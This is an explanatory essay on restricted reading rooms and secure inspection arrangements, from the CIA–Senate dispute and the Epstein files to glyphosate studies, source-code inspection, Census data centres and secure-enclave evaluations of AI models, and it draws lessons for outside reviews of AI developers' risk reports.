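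The same year, staff found drafts of the Panetta review, an internal CIA summary of much of the same material. Feinstein said the review acknowledged serious wrongdoing by the agency. Most of the drafts later disappeared from the system too. In June 2013, the CIA disputed parts of the committee's 6,300-page study, including, by Feinstein's account, some points that the agency's own review had accepted.

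Staff then took a printed part of the review to a safe in the Senate, which gave the committee a copy that the CIA could not delete. Under the 2009 arrangement, CIA reviewers were supposed to check documents before they left the building, in effect an output review. The staff skipped this step and blacked out sensitive names and places themselves. Feinstein thought this respected the spirit of the agreement, though the CIA could reasonably disagree.

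### The search of the committee's drive

In late 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA in writing for the complete Panetta review. CIA officials suspected that her staff had some of it, partly because of this request and partly because a draft Senate report used language very similar to the review's. In January 2014 they decided to check whether the staff had it.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes how a CIA lawyer had technicians use their administrator rights to enter the Senate committee's drive three times between 9 and 12 January. On 14 January the director, John Brennan, ordered the agency to stop, but the security office then ran a keyword search through all the emails the committee's majority staff had sent on the network and read some of them.

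The inspector general, the CIA's internal watchdog, concluded that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. The technicians had also been less than candid in interviews about it. The CIA had reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime, but the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found the accusation unsupported by the facts, because the official who made it had relied on inaccurate information. The Justice Department opened no criminal investigation of either side.

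A board that Brennan set up to review the findings judged the agency less harshly. It counted only five emails that CIA staff had wrongly read, none of them substantive. CIA employees had often searched the committee's side of the network before, sometimes because the committee's staff had asked for help finding a document. Every time the committee's staff logged in, they clicked past a warning that the agency might monitor them and that they had "no expectation of privacy".

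The board also gave examples of why the CIA might want to monitor readers. One staff member, who later left the committee's team over misconduct on the network, had reported having a camera in the secure building. Another had tried to get around a block on printing a sensitive document.

The two sides never signed a final agreement on who could enter the committee's drive, and the board found no procedure for handling a suspected security breach. The inspector general thought their letters had still established a common understanding that only technicians could enter the drive, and only for technical work. Both sides may have been in a hurry to start, but access rules are much easier to settle before anyone has found an embarrassing document.

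The search tool did not enforce access rights from 2009 until April 2013, according to an account of the inspector general's findings quoted in emptywheel's *How CIA Criminalized a Senate Staffer Google Search* (2015). In November 2012 a committee staff member found that the tool was indexing the staff's own work and asked the CIA to make it stop. A search tool supplied by the holder can therefore unintentionally expose files on either side.

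### Four computers at the Justice Department

In 2026 the Justice Department ran a much stricter reading room. A new law, the Epstein Files Transparency Act, required it to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The department released more than three million pages, but many members of Congress thought the redactions were excessive. From 9 February, members could read less redacted versions at a department building.

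Axios' *Why Congress gets to see unredacted Epstein files* (2026) describes the reading room's initial rules. The room was open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, and members had to give 24 hours' notice. They could not bring electronic devices or staff. There were four computers, in what one Democratic member called "a really tiny room", and each member had a personal login and password.

Members could take notes, but only on loose sheets that the department supplied. Three senior House Democrats, Raskin, Garcia and Jayapal (2026), complained that they could not even bring in printouts of the files the department had already published. A reader would naturally compare the public page with the reading-room copy to see what had been redacted.

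The Democrats also calculated that checking 3.5 million pages on four computers would take at least 7.5 years. If all four were in use 45 hours a week, that allows about 72 seconds a page, which seems a reasonable pace. Nobody needed to read everything, but members without staff or an index had little guidance on where to start.

The department's letter of invitation had said it would log the dates and times of members' visits. It did not mention searches, according to a letter of complaint from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2026). Pramila Jayapal, one of the three members who later complained about the printouts, visited on 10 February. The next day Attorney General Pam Bondi testified before the House Judiciary Committee, and photographs showed her holding a page headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History". CBS News' *Bondi had list of a Democratic lawmaker's Epstein files "search history"*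 reported that the page listed at least eight files, with numbers and short descriptions. Jayapal confirmed that the list was accurate.

The department told CBS News that it logged every search on its computers to keep victims' details from getting out. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters that nobody should be tracking what members read, but that he was sure the tracking had been an oversight.

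The evidence for the logging is therefore about as good as it could be. It's less clear how Bondi's staff used the list. The Democrats believed the staff had used it to prepare her for hostile questions, and Jayapal did ask her about two of the listed files at the hearing. The Democrats also wrote that the department appeared to be recording members' handwritten notes, but their letter gave no evidence for this.

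The stated reason for the log, protecting victims, is serious. The department had already exposed victims' names in the public release, and a log could help trace another leak. But an investigator could have kept the log for that purpose, and the Attorney General did not need to bring it to a hearing where the reader was about to question her.

### The interviews that were not there

The department had also withheld about three million pages. It said it withheld many of them because they duplicated files it had published. Members in the reading room could not check this claim, but journalists outside used two old lists to check part of it.

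Before the 2021 trial of Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's associate, prosecutors gave her lawyers logs of the evidence. The Justice Department later published these logs with the rest of the Epstein files. In the CNN report *Dozens of FBI records apparently missing from Epstein files*, Tolan and Chapman found serial numbers in the logs for about 325 records of FBI witness interviews. More than 90 of those records did not seem to be on the department's website.

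An NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public (2026) compared three sets of serial numbers stamped on the files and found 53 pages apparently missing. The pages were about a woman who had accused President Trump of sexual assault, which he denies, and included three interviews with her.

The department first said that it had produced everything the law required. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, then said he had checked the unredacted logs and that the department appeared to have withheld her interviews illegally, according to Fortune (2026). On 5 March, nine days after the CNN and NPR reports, the department published more of the files. It said staff had "incorrectly coded" them "as duplicative", according to Fortune's *DOJ releases missing files with unconfirmed allegations about Trump from the 1980s* (2026). A later NPR report, on WYSU (2026), put the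 number of miscoded documents at 15.

The comparison with the logs was a good but imprecise test. Tolan and Chapman warned that some of the 90 records might be on the website under other numbers, and about a dozen others that had seemed to be missing the week before had since reappeared. The collection kept changing, and by late February the department had taken down more than 47,000 published files, by CBS News' count. The department said it had temporarily removed one of the logs to redact victims' details, which may explain many of the other removals too.

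Democrats complained about the release, and in November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee also criticised the administration's handling of it, according to Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

### The pesticide makers' room in Brussels

A company's AI risk report is more like the studies that pesticide makers put on display in 2016, which were their own research into whether glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, was safe.

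The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, but a World Health Organization assessment had concluded the opposite. According to Greens/EFA's *MEPs protest on Right to Know Day against fake transparency on glyphosate*, EFSA attributed the difference to its use of unpublished studies that the WHO had not seen. Outsiders therefore needed those studies to judge which body was right.

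Four Green members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for them. In March 2016 officials from EFSA and the European Commission held a call with the industry about another request, for three cancer studies. Notes of the call, *BTO, Discussion re access to glyphosate information* (2016), from the environmental group Global 2000, list three options. EFSA could send out redacted copies after consulting the owners, which was the normal procedure. It could also publish the studies or offer a reading room, but both needed the industry's agreement.

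EFSA then suggested a reading room to the four members. Their group, Greens/EFA, wrote in *EU Food Safety Authority proposes secure reading room* that it feared a dangerous precedent, because the members had made their request under a law on public access to documents. In April the EU's health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, asked the companies to publish the cancer studies, according to a EurActiv report carried by Pitchcare. The companies opened their own reading room instead.

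The Glyphosate Task Force, a consortium of 22 companies including Monsanto, announced the opening of the reading room in August 2016. The room held 71 toxicology studies, which the task force said had very limited redactions. It was more open than any of the government rooms, because anyone who registered and accepted the conditions could enter without a security clearance or a seat in a parliament.

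Visitors had to lock away phones, laptops and memory sticks, and could not make copies. Two guards protected the room. The companies also reserved the right to tell any consortium member which people had visited, according to the rules quoted in *Taking copies is forbidden*, an article by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops.

Critics mainly complained that nobody could reanalyse the data. This seems right, since checking an animal study often means entering each animal's results into a spreadsheet and rerunning the statistics. The Study 329 team found reanalysis hard even with a computer. The Greens added that the companies were showing only some of the studies and offered no way to search them.

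The rule on visitors' names may have done more harm than it seems. A toxicologist might hope to work with one of the 22 companies later, or might not want a legal department to know that she had visited. The rule applied only if a company asked, but visitors had to accept it before reading anything. Its purpose is unclear, since the guards could have kept the register themselves.

EFSA and national regulators had already received the studies in the room. If a company had altered a study before putting it on the shelf, an official with the original could have caught the change, though a visitor could not. AI reviewers usually lack this safeguard.

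The room was open for two or three months. On 29 September 2016 EFSA agreed to release most of the raw data to the Green members and to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In its announcement, *EFSA commits to disclosing glyphosate raw data to CEO and Green MEPs* (2016), the group argued that regulators should publish companies' data as soon as they receive it.

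EFSA still withheld the parts of the cancer studies that described the methods and discussed the results, so the four members sued. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour. Farmers deliberately release glyphosate into the environment, and under EU law the public interest in information about such emissions overrides a company's commercial interests. No similar rule covers the training of an AI model, so this precedent is unlikely to force a developer to disclose documents.

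The EU then changed its law through Regulation 2019/1381, which since March 2021 has required EFSA to publish the studies that companies submit with their applications, apart from confidential details. The regulation also requires both the company and the laboratory to notify EFSA when the company commissions a study to support an application, so the company can hide an unwelcome result only if the laboratory also fails to report the study.

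### How to find out what is missing

The simplest remedy for omission is an index of everything the holder has on a subject, including what it withholds. The Maxwell logs show how well this can work. They also suggest that the best index is one made earlier for another purpose. A holder who writes an index for a reviewer can leave a document out of both the index and the reading room. The prosecutors who listed the interviews for Maxwell's lawyers had no reason to think about what would embarrass the government years later.

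An AI developer could get a similar result by having its computers number and log every safety test as it starts. If a risk report describes 12 runs of a test for sabotage and the log shows 40, the reviewer can ask about the other 28. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a software bug, but without the log she would not have known to ask. Each entry needs only a number, a date and the name of the test, so the log should reveal little to a competitor. However, the developer controls the software, with no outside laboratory to contradict it, and the log cannot show tests that the company decided not to run.

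When the holder says that a large set of documents is irrelevant or duplicated, a reviewer can check a random sample. If 1% of the three million withheld Epstein pages (30,000 pages) were wrongly withheld, a random sample of 300 pages would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But if only the 53 pages that NPR identified were wrongly withheld, the same sample would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including one. Sampling is therefore good at catching careless or wholesale withholding but nearly useless against a holder who hides a handful of damaging documents, which is probably the case that matters most.

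A reviewer who suspects that a particular document is missing needs the right to ask for it by name and get an answer. This worked fairly quickly for the Epstein interviews, but the department had a legal duty to publish and several news organisations were pressing it. Feinstein had neither advantage when she asked the CIA for the Panetta review. The agency refused because the document was part of its internal deliberations, and her request helped alert officials to what her staff already had.

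For AI reviews, the right to request documents would be stronger if the developer had to reply by a deadline and the reviewer could publish how many requests the developer had refused. Publishing that number would reveal no secrets, and readers told that the reviewer asked for nine documents and received four would probably understand that the review was based on incomplete evidence.

### How to keep the text from changing

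A fixed copy held by a third party protects against later changes. The Senate's safe served this purpose for part of the Panetta review. If the committee had also lodged a copy of every document it received, the 926 documents the CIA removed would still have been on record.

Such a copy gives a thief another place to look, which is the danger that reading rooms exist to avoid. A developer could reduce this danger by encrypting the copy and giving the key to somebody else, so that a thief would have to break into both places.

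A simpler method is to record a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct a long report from its hash. A common type has 64 characters, which a reviewer could copy by hand in a few minutes. If the developer later produced a file with a different hash, the reviewer would know it wasn't the one she had read. But a hash can't recover a deleted document, and she would need assurance that the computer in the room had calculated it correctly.

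Nuclear inspectors face a related problem because countries are reluctant to hand over the designs of their nuclear plants. Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency's model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s, lets a state ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to the agency. The state must keep the information readily available there so that inspectors can examine it again.

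This arrangement requires the document to remain available in the reading room. A similar requirement in the CIA's arrangement with the Senate would have made the removal of documents a clear breach. The inspectors can also visit the plant and compare it with the drawings, a check that most readers of restricted documents can't make. For an AI system, the equivalent includes checking that the inspected code is the code in use.

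California is one of two American states that require developers to keep what they redact. Its SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets a frontier developer redact its published safety documents for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

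The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

These duties should make it riskier to lose or rewrite an awkward passage, because an investigator might ask for it years later. They are weaker than a deposit, since the developer keeps the only copy. They also protect only text that the developer wrote and then redacted from a published document, so they don't cover a failed test that the draft never mentioned.

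### How to keep the holder from watching

A neutral host could guard against surveillance of the readers and later changes to the files. Feinstein argued that the CIA could not have removed documents if her staff had read them in the Senate, and Raskin and colleagues asked the Justice Department to put its computers on Capitol grounds. But a neutral host would not have helped with documents that were left out in either case. The CIA's contractors screened every page before the committee saw it, and they would have done the same for documents sent to the Senate.

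It's also unclear who would host a room for AI companies. A regulator or an audit firm could, but holding papers from several developers would make it as attractive to thieves as METR. A sensible compromise might be to keep the room in the developer's building but have an outsider run the computer, which would not be connected to the developer's network. The developer could still search visitors at the door, but its technicians would have no administrator rights to abuse.

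The other possibility is to keep a log that the holder of the documents can't read. Someone independent could keep it and open it only after a suspected leak, under rules both sides had signed beforehand. The Justice Department could still have protected victims, and Bondi would have had no list of searches to bring to the hearing. The Democrats wanted no logging of searches at all, which is understandable after what happened to Jayapal, but that would make leaks harder to trace.

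The CIA dispute is a harder test, because officials believed that a breach had already happened and wanted an answer within days. Brennan proposed a joint investigation only after his staff had searched the committee's drive, and the committee declined. An independent log-keeper could have told both sides whether committee staff had opened the review and how they had found it, without anyone reading their emails. That would probably have been slower than the CIA's own search, but a delay of a few days seems acceptable for a risk report, since the main defence against copying is an alert supervisor.

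Reviewers can protect themselves to some extent. Someone who asks for every file on a subject reveals less than someone who asks for one memo. A reader with a paper copy leaves no search history, though a guard may notice where she stops.

A reviewer most needs to keep what she is looking for secret early in a review, when the developer could remove a document before she reaches it. Later she will usually want the developer's staff to know what concerns her, because she needs their answers. When METR asked Anthropic about the failed 4% of a scan, it revealed where its reviewers saw a weakness, and it got a better explanation as a result.

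## Inspection rooms with computers: source code, training data and statistical records

In American patent lawsuits, an expert for one company often has to read the other company's source code, the instructions its programmers write. The code can run to millions of lines and may be that company's most valuable secret. Courts often have it placed on a computer in a reading room, where the expert can search it, and a judge settles disputes about the rules. When Kipping read the TTIP texts in Berlin, she had no search tool and no judge to settle disputes.

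### Source code in American lawsuits

The US District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a template that the two sides in a case can adapt, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*. Under its optional section on source code, the code sits on a secured computer with no internet connection, normally at the office of the holder's lawyers. The holder must supply the code in searchable form, and visitors may not copy any of it onto a device.

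The holder may watch visitors, but only to make sure nobody is copying. Compiling the list of Jayapal's searches that Bondi brought to a hearing would probably have broken such a rule.

Visitors can request paper copies of limited portions of the code that they reasonably need for a court filing, an expert's report or testimony, but not just to read the code elsewhere. The template sets no maximum number of pages, but the holder can challenge a request it thinks is too large, and the visitor's side must then justify it. The holder numbers each page. The visitor's side must lock the copies away and may not scan them.

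A similar rule could let reviewers of a risk report take out a few numbered pages, kept under lock, so that a second expert could check the passage behind a finding. The rest of the document would stay in the room.

The template has no rule on notes, so the two sides have to agree on one or ask the judge. When EPL Holdings sued Apple, the court let Apple require EPL's experts to take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied, according to eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. It also banned phones, and Apple promised to provide a land line. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a guide for lawyers and experts, cites a 2012 article on stricter orders that allowed only handwritten notes, put supervisors in the room and limited how far experts could study the code elsewhere.

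The court's template also restricts which experts may see the code, because a ban on copying can't stop them from remembering it. An expert may not be a past or present employee of either company or of a competitor, or expect to become one. The side that hires the expert must give the holder her CV and a list of everyone who has paid for her professional work in the past five years. The holder then has 14 days to object. If the two sides can't agree, the judge decides, and the holder must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for this expert to see the code.

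Another optional clause bars anyone who has read the code from drafting patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends.

An AI developer could ask its reviewers for a similar promise, for instance not to work on training models at a rival for two years. This would partly protect secrets that are short enough to remember. Copying the rule about past employers would probably be a mistake, though. Many people who understand how companies train frontier models have worked for one of those companies, so the rule would exclude some of the best reviewers.

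In a lawsuit, a judge can punish anyone who breaks these promises. A developer that opened a room voluntarily would have to rely on a contract, and so would a reviewer who thought the developer was hiding too much.

### OpenAI's training data

Lawyers have used a room like this to inspect an AI company's data. Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates, Paul Tremblay and other authors sued OpenAI, accusing it of training its models on pirated books. In September 2024 OpenAI agreed to let their representatives inspect its training data. It had never let an outside party view this data before, according to Futurism.

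Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) describes the terms for inspecting OpenAI's training data. Visitors had to go to OpenAI's San Francisco office, show identification, sign a log and sign a confidentiality agreement. The data was on a secured computer with no network connection. Visitors could take notes by hand or on a second computer, but could not copy training data into their notes.

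A news report quoted in a forum thread, *Open AI to show its work*, adds that visitors could not bring phones, cameras or computers. At the end of each day, the authors' lawyers could copy their electronic notes onto another device while OpenAI's representatives watched.

Inspecting training data requires a computer. A terabyte of plain text holds roughly 170 billion words, which would take one person more than 1,000 years to read nonstop. The only practical way to check whether the data includes a particular novel is to search for sentences from that novel.

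The ban on copying makes it harder for a lawyer to prove what she found, because she can't copy out a chapter as evidence. She can presumably record which file it was in and where it started, so that both sides can look at it again in front of a judge.

OpenAI's representatives had a reason to watch the copying of notes, since somebody might have hidden a long extract in them. But a representative who can check the notes can also read them, which was Boxer's objection to the TPP room. Notes and search results that exist only on the holder's machine can also disappear if a technician resets it. A reader who has spent weeks writing searches needs a backup that the holder's staff can't erase.

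OpenAI has since also wanted a restricted room for its users' conversations with its models, which The New York Times sought as evidence in its own case. OpenAI said that the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would be able to read the conversations, and that it would push for them to do so only in "a secured environment". The company had a better reason for secrecy here than protecting its business, because the conversations could contain private details about people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

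The authors' and publishers' combined cases were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. It is therefore too early to tell how much the inspection helped.

### Huawei's code and Huawei's equipment

Searching is useful only if the computer in the room holds the genuine files. Britain had lasting trouble with this when it inspected products from Huawei, a Chinese supplier of equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei's British subsidiary owned an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, which held the products' source code and examined it for security problems. An oversight board reported on the centre to the UK's national security adviser, including in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

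Reading the code turned up problems. The 2019 report identified "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to the law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

But Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explained that the board could not properly verify that Huawei's equipment ran the code supplied for inspection. In principle, Huawei could have shown the inspectors a clean version and sold equipment with a backdoor. Even without deceit, identical hardware in different parts of a network could run different software versions, and some might lack fixes that others had.

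The difficulty is that the inspectors read source code, but the equipment ran a binary, a file of instructions for the machine. A program called a compiler translates the source code into the binary.

Inspectors can try to compile the code they were shown and check whether the result matches the file in the equipment. But compiling the same code twice can give slightly different files, because the compiler may add the date or a folder name. Even one such difference changes the file's hash, so a harmless mismatch is hard to tell from one caused by deception.

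The solution is a repeatable build, in which the company fixes these details so that the same source code always produces the same binary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted this for every Huawei product in the country, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported considerable progress on matching binaries during 2020, but saw no overall improvement that year towards the engineering and security quality the UK expected.

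So the centre could do useful work before it had solved the matching problem. A serious flaw in the inspected code is worth repairing even if some equipment runs another version. A finding that the code is safe is much less useful, because it may not apply to the equipment. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with an AI model has the same problem if customers use a different version.

### Rooms where economists run their own analyses

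The US Census Bureau holds detailed records on individual people and businesses, and it cannot legally publish anything that identifies them. Economists want to use these records because averages hide details such as how a policy affects small groups. In 1982 the bureau set up a centre for this research, but outsiders had to travel to its headquarters near Washington. Between 1994 and 2019, it worked with universities to open 31 secure data centres in other cities. Pittsburgh recently got one, joining 37 others, according to an interview in the Miami Herald (2026).

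A researcher first submits a proposal to the Census Bureau, which judges it on merit, feasibility, the risk of exposing someone's data and the benefit to the bureau. She then passes a background check and swears an oath of confidentiality, which makes her liable to the same penalties as the bureau's employees. The room has cameras, controlled doors and a Census employee on site. The records stay on the bureau's servers elsewhere, where the researcher's programs run.

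Inside the room, a researcher can see the individual records and analyse them with her own programs. The strictest control is the output review, in which officials check every result for numbers that could identify a person or company. For instance, if a table gives the total sales of the only two steelmakers in a county, each company can subtract its own sales and learn its rival's.

This arrangement gives researchers a lot of freedom inside the room, and in some ways it is a good model for reviewing AI safety evidence such as test transcripts. A reviewer could sort and count thousands of transcripts and take out only a table. But the output review would be harder to run fairly, because a developer's employee may well care whether that table makes the company look careless, while a Census official has little interest in whether a study finds that a policy raised wages. The official can also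 check a table for small groups, but deciding whether a sentence on training would help a competitor requires a judgement about the market.

### What a nearby centre did for research

The contribution of such rooms is hard to measure because the economists who use them may be better researchers or have more resources than those who don't. To address this, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, used the fact that the centres opened in different places in different years. They followed 10,060 US economists who worked mainly with data, and compared those at institutions with a centre with those at institutions without one. They controlled for lasting differences between individual researchers and for yearly trends among universities of similar standing.

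Having a centre at their own institution increased researchers' use of the confidential data by 116% to 118% of the sample average. These researchers also published about 18% more articles in top-ranked journals. Government reports and other policy documents cited their work more often.

Nagaraj and Tranchero found no sign that the centres went to universities whose economics departments were already improving, which could have been another explanation for their findings. Users and administrators told them in interviews that openings often depended on accidents such as a change in university leadership. The National Science Foundation, which helped to pay for the centres, wanted to spread them around the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one.

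The evidence that distance matters is therefore fairly strong, and the effect is surprisingly large given that researchers could already travel to a centre or work with someone with access. One administrator said a one-hour commute was enough to stop a researcher from ever applying (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026, *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*).

Only part of the 18% increase came from people who used the data themselves. Some of their colleagues seem to have become more productive by taking up similar topics and methods. The effect was absent in departments where nobody used the data.

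The rooms also attracted few researchers. Nagaraj and colleagues found 589 papers that used confidential Census data among 91,570 economics articles published between 1991 and 2019. The share rose over that time, but only from 0.21% to 1.27%. The users tended to be well established. Some 59% of the papers using the data had an author who had already published in one of the five leading journals, compared with 38% of other papers.

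This suggests that an AI developer with one room in San Francisco would mostly attract reviewers who live nearby or whose employers pay for travel. More rooms would help, and they need not be very expensive. The Census network cost over $7 million a year as of 2021, or a little over $200,000 per centre, excluding rent and setup costs. Some northern European countries avoid the travel by letting researchers connect remotely, on special devices that check who is using them.

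The study compared economists near a centre with economists far from one. Both groups faced the same rules, so the comparison measures only the effect of distance. It can't be used to estimate how much a secure room slows people down, which is the question Volkov and colleagues raised.

### A test inside sealed hardware

In a Census centre, the researcher can see the records. Some proposals for AI would let only the evaluator's program into the room, where it would run on the weights and send out results that both sides had agreed to release.

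The room in this case is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that its owner can't look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so someone who inspected the memory directly would find only scrambled data.

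The chip also signs a hash of the software that the enclave is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hash with the one they expected. This process, called attestation, automates the comparison that Huawei's inspectors struggled to make. It also needs repeatable builds, because a hash is little use to outsiders who can't reproduce it from published source code.

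Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who works with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, has proposed using enclaves to look inside a model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to understand a model's internal workings to find hidden risks. Pour Demain later designed a system for this, which McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The unsigned abstract of *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar architecture.

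1. Agreement. The developer and the evaluator settle which test will run and which results may leave.
2. Attestation. The enclave starts, and each side checks that it is running the software they agreed on.
3. Loading. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the test questions and the code for the test.
4. Measurement. The test reaches the model through a standard interface that never shows the weights themselves. It can record activations, the numbers that the model computes while working on an answer. It can also change those numbers to see how the answer changes, see which parts of the model handle a given word, and calculate how much each part of a question affects the answer.
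5. Exit. A separate set of controls restricts and records what leaves the enclave, so the evaluator receives the agreed results and the weights stay inside.

An inspection room with computers would give evaluators some of what Brundage and colleagues call white-box access without giving them the model. It could also hide the test questions from the developer, which would protect evaluators from being watched.

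Controlling what leaves the room is probably the hardest step to get right. Suppose a model has 60 layers and computes 6,000 activations in each layer for every word. An evaluator who took out the raw activations for a single word would have 360,000 numbers and would know the number of layers and their width. A ban on copying doesn't protect secrets this short, and McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

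The developer could let only a summary leave the room, such as how often a lie detector built on the model's activations gave the right answer. But a summary shows only what the evaluator thought to measure, and an evaluator who sees only an average might miss a strange result in one conversation.

### What the trials have demonstrated

Three trials have tested parts of this idea on different models.

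| Trial | Model | Were the weights secret? | Did the test look inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | No | No |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes | No |

None of them looked inside a model whose weights were secret, which is the whole purpose of Tlaie's design.

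The 2024 trial was a practice run in which Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the British institute tested it with public biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. According to Trask and colleagues, the evaluation used only five rows of the biology data. The trial showed that a company and a government body could each approve what the other wanted to run, although neither was protecting secret material.

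Pour Demain used a far larger model, with about 744 billion parameters, and recorded its activations with a tool from the British institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave made this work about a third slower. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave and so has an interest in the result, but they explain the delay convincingly.

An enclave normally slows a model by only 5% to 7%. Most of the delay comes from encrypting messages between the computer's main processor and the graphics chips that run the model. The processor can usually start a long, prerecorded sequence of operations with one message, but the recording tool has to stop at each layer to copy the activations, so the processor must send hundreds of messages for every word. When the researchers turned off the prerecorded sequences without using the tool, the enclave caused nearly the same delay. Better software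 could therefore reduce the delay, and even a slowdown of a third seems acceptable for an occasional safety test.

The Gemini trial, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, was the first with secrets on both sides. AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, tested the model with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions.

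OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the PySyft software collected each side's code and ran it only after both had approved. Normally each side would have to read all of the other's code first to make sure it didn't secretly send anything out. Trask and colleagues propose a way for each side to hide part of its code. The hidden part may use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two sets of numbers, and none of these can send data out of the enclave.

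This protection was incomplete in the actual trial. Google's code for running Gemini used the company's private operations as well as public ones, and replacing the private ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not be sure what all of the code did, but it knew about the problem and chose to go ahead.

There were two other gaps. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the enclave's software and get the same hash, because Google's private signing keys go into the builds. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

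Enclaves protect users from the company that owns the computers, as long as that company doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer. In this trial, Google owned the computers and the model, and helped check that the enclave was genuine. AVERI still had better protection than if it had typed its questions into Google's public service, but it had to trust the company it was testing more than the design is meant to require. A second cloud provider and an independent verifier would make the next trial much more convincing.

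The model was also small enough to run on one graphics chip. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the largest models will need many chips with encrypted connections between them. They think the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, and they want to automate most of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

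The abstract of *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the enclave hardware in Tlaie's design as ready for production, but the standard interface still has to be built and tested. Nobody has shown how much an evaluator could learn about a secret model by asking for many small, permitted results and combining them. A developer will probably want to see a team of experts try this and fail before it puts its best model in the enclave.

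The need for approval may also suit evaluators with a fixed list of questions best, since they need approval only once. An evaluator who wants to follow up an odd finding may have to write new code and wait for the developer to approve it, and the developer learns a little about what she has found from each request. In a Census centre, by contrast, the researcher can run a new analysis as soon as she thinks of it, and officials check it only if she wants to take the result away.

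Finally, an enclave does not show that the tested model is the one the public uses. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that one benefit for auditors is knowing that the weights are correct. A hash can prove that the developer loaded the agreed file, but the developer could still serve customers a different one.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a remedy and tests a prototype on Amazon's enclaves. The enclave would sign the test results, and a public registry would list them so that users could check that the model they were using had passed. For this to work, the developer would have to run its public service with attestation too. The slowdown of 5% to 7% may be acceptable, but running a service this way is a much bigger commitment than lending a model to an evaluator for an afternoon.

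## What outside reviewers inside AI companies may see and publish

An enclave lets an evaluator test a secret model, but not ask the engineers what worries them about it. In 2026 several frontier developers began letting outsiders question their engineers as well. For its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) relied on a text and written answers from Anthropic, as well as public sources and its own earlier tests. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside reviewers work inside the company.

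Outside reviewers inside AI companies see much more than visitors to a reading room do. They can also publish more than readers of the TTIP texts could, but the developer still decides how much of their evidence the public sees.

### The pilot with four companies

METR's pilot assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, was an intermediate stage. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was.

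METR designed the review to cover each company as a whole, without tying it to a particular model's release, so that it could be repeated periodically. A review done only at release can come too late if the danger is in how a company uses a model before anyone outside knows about it.

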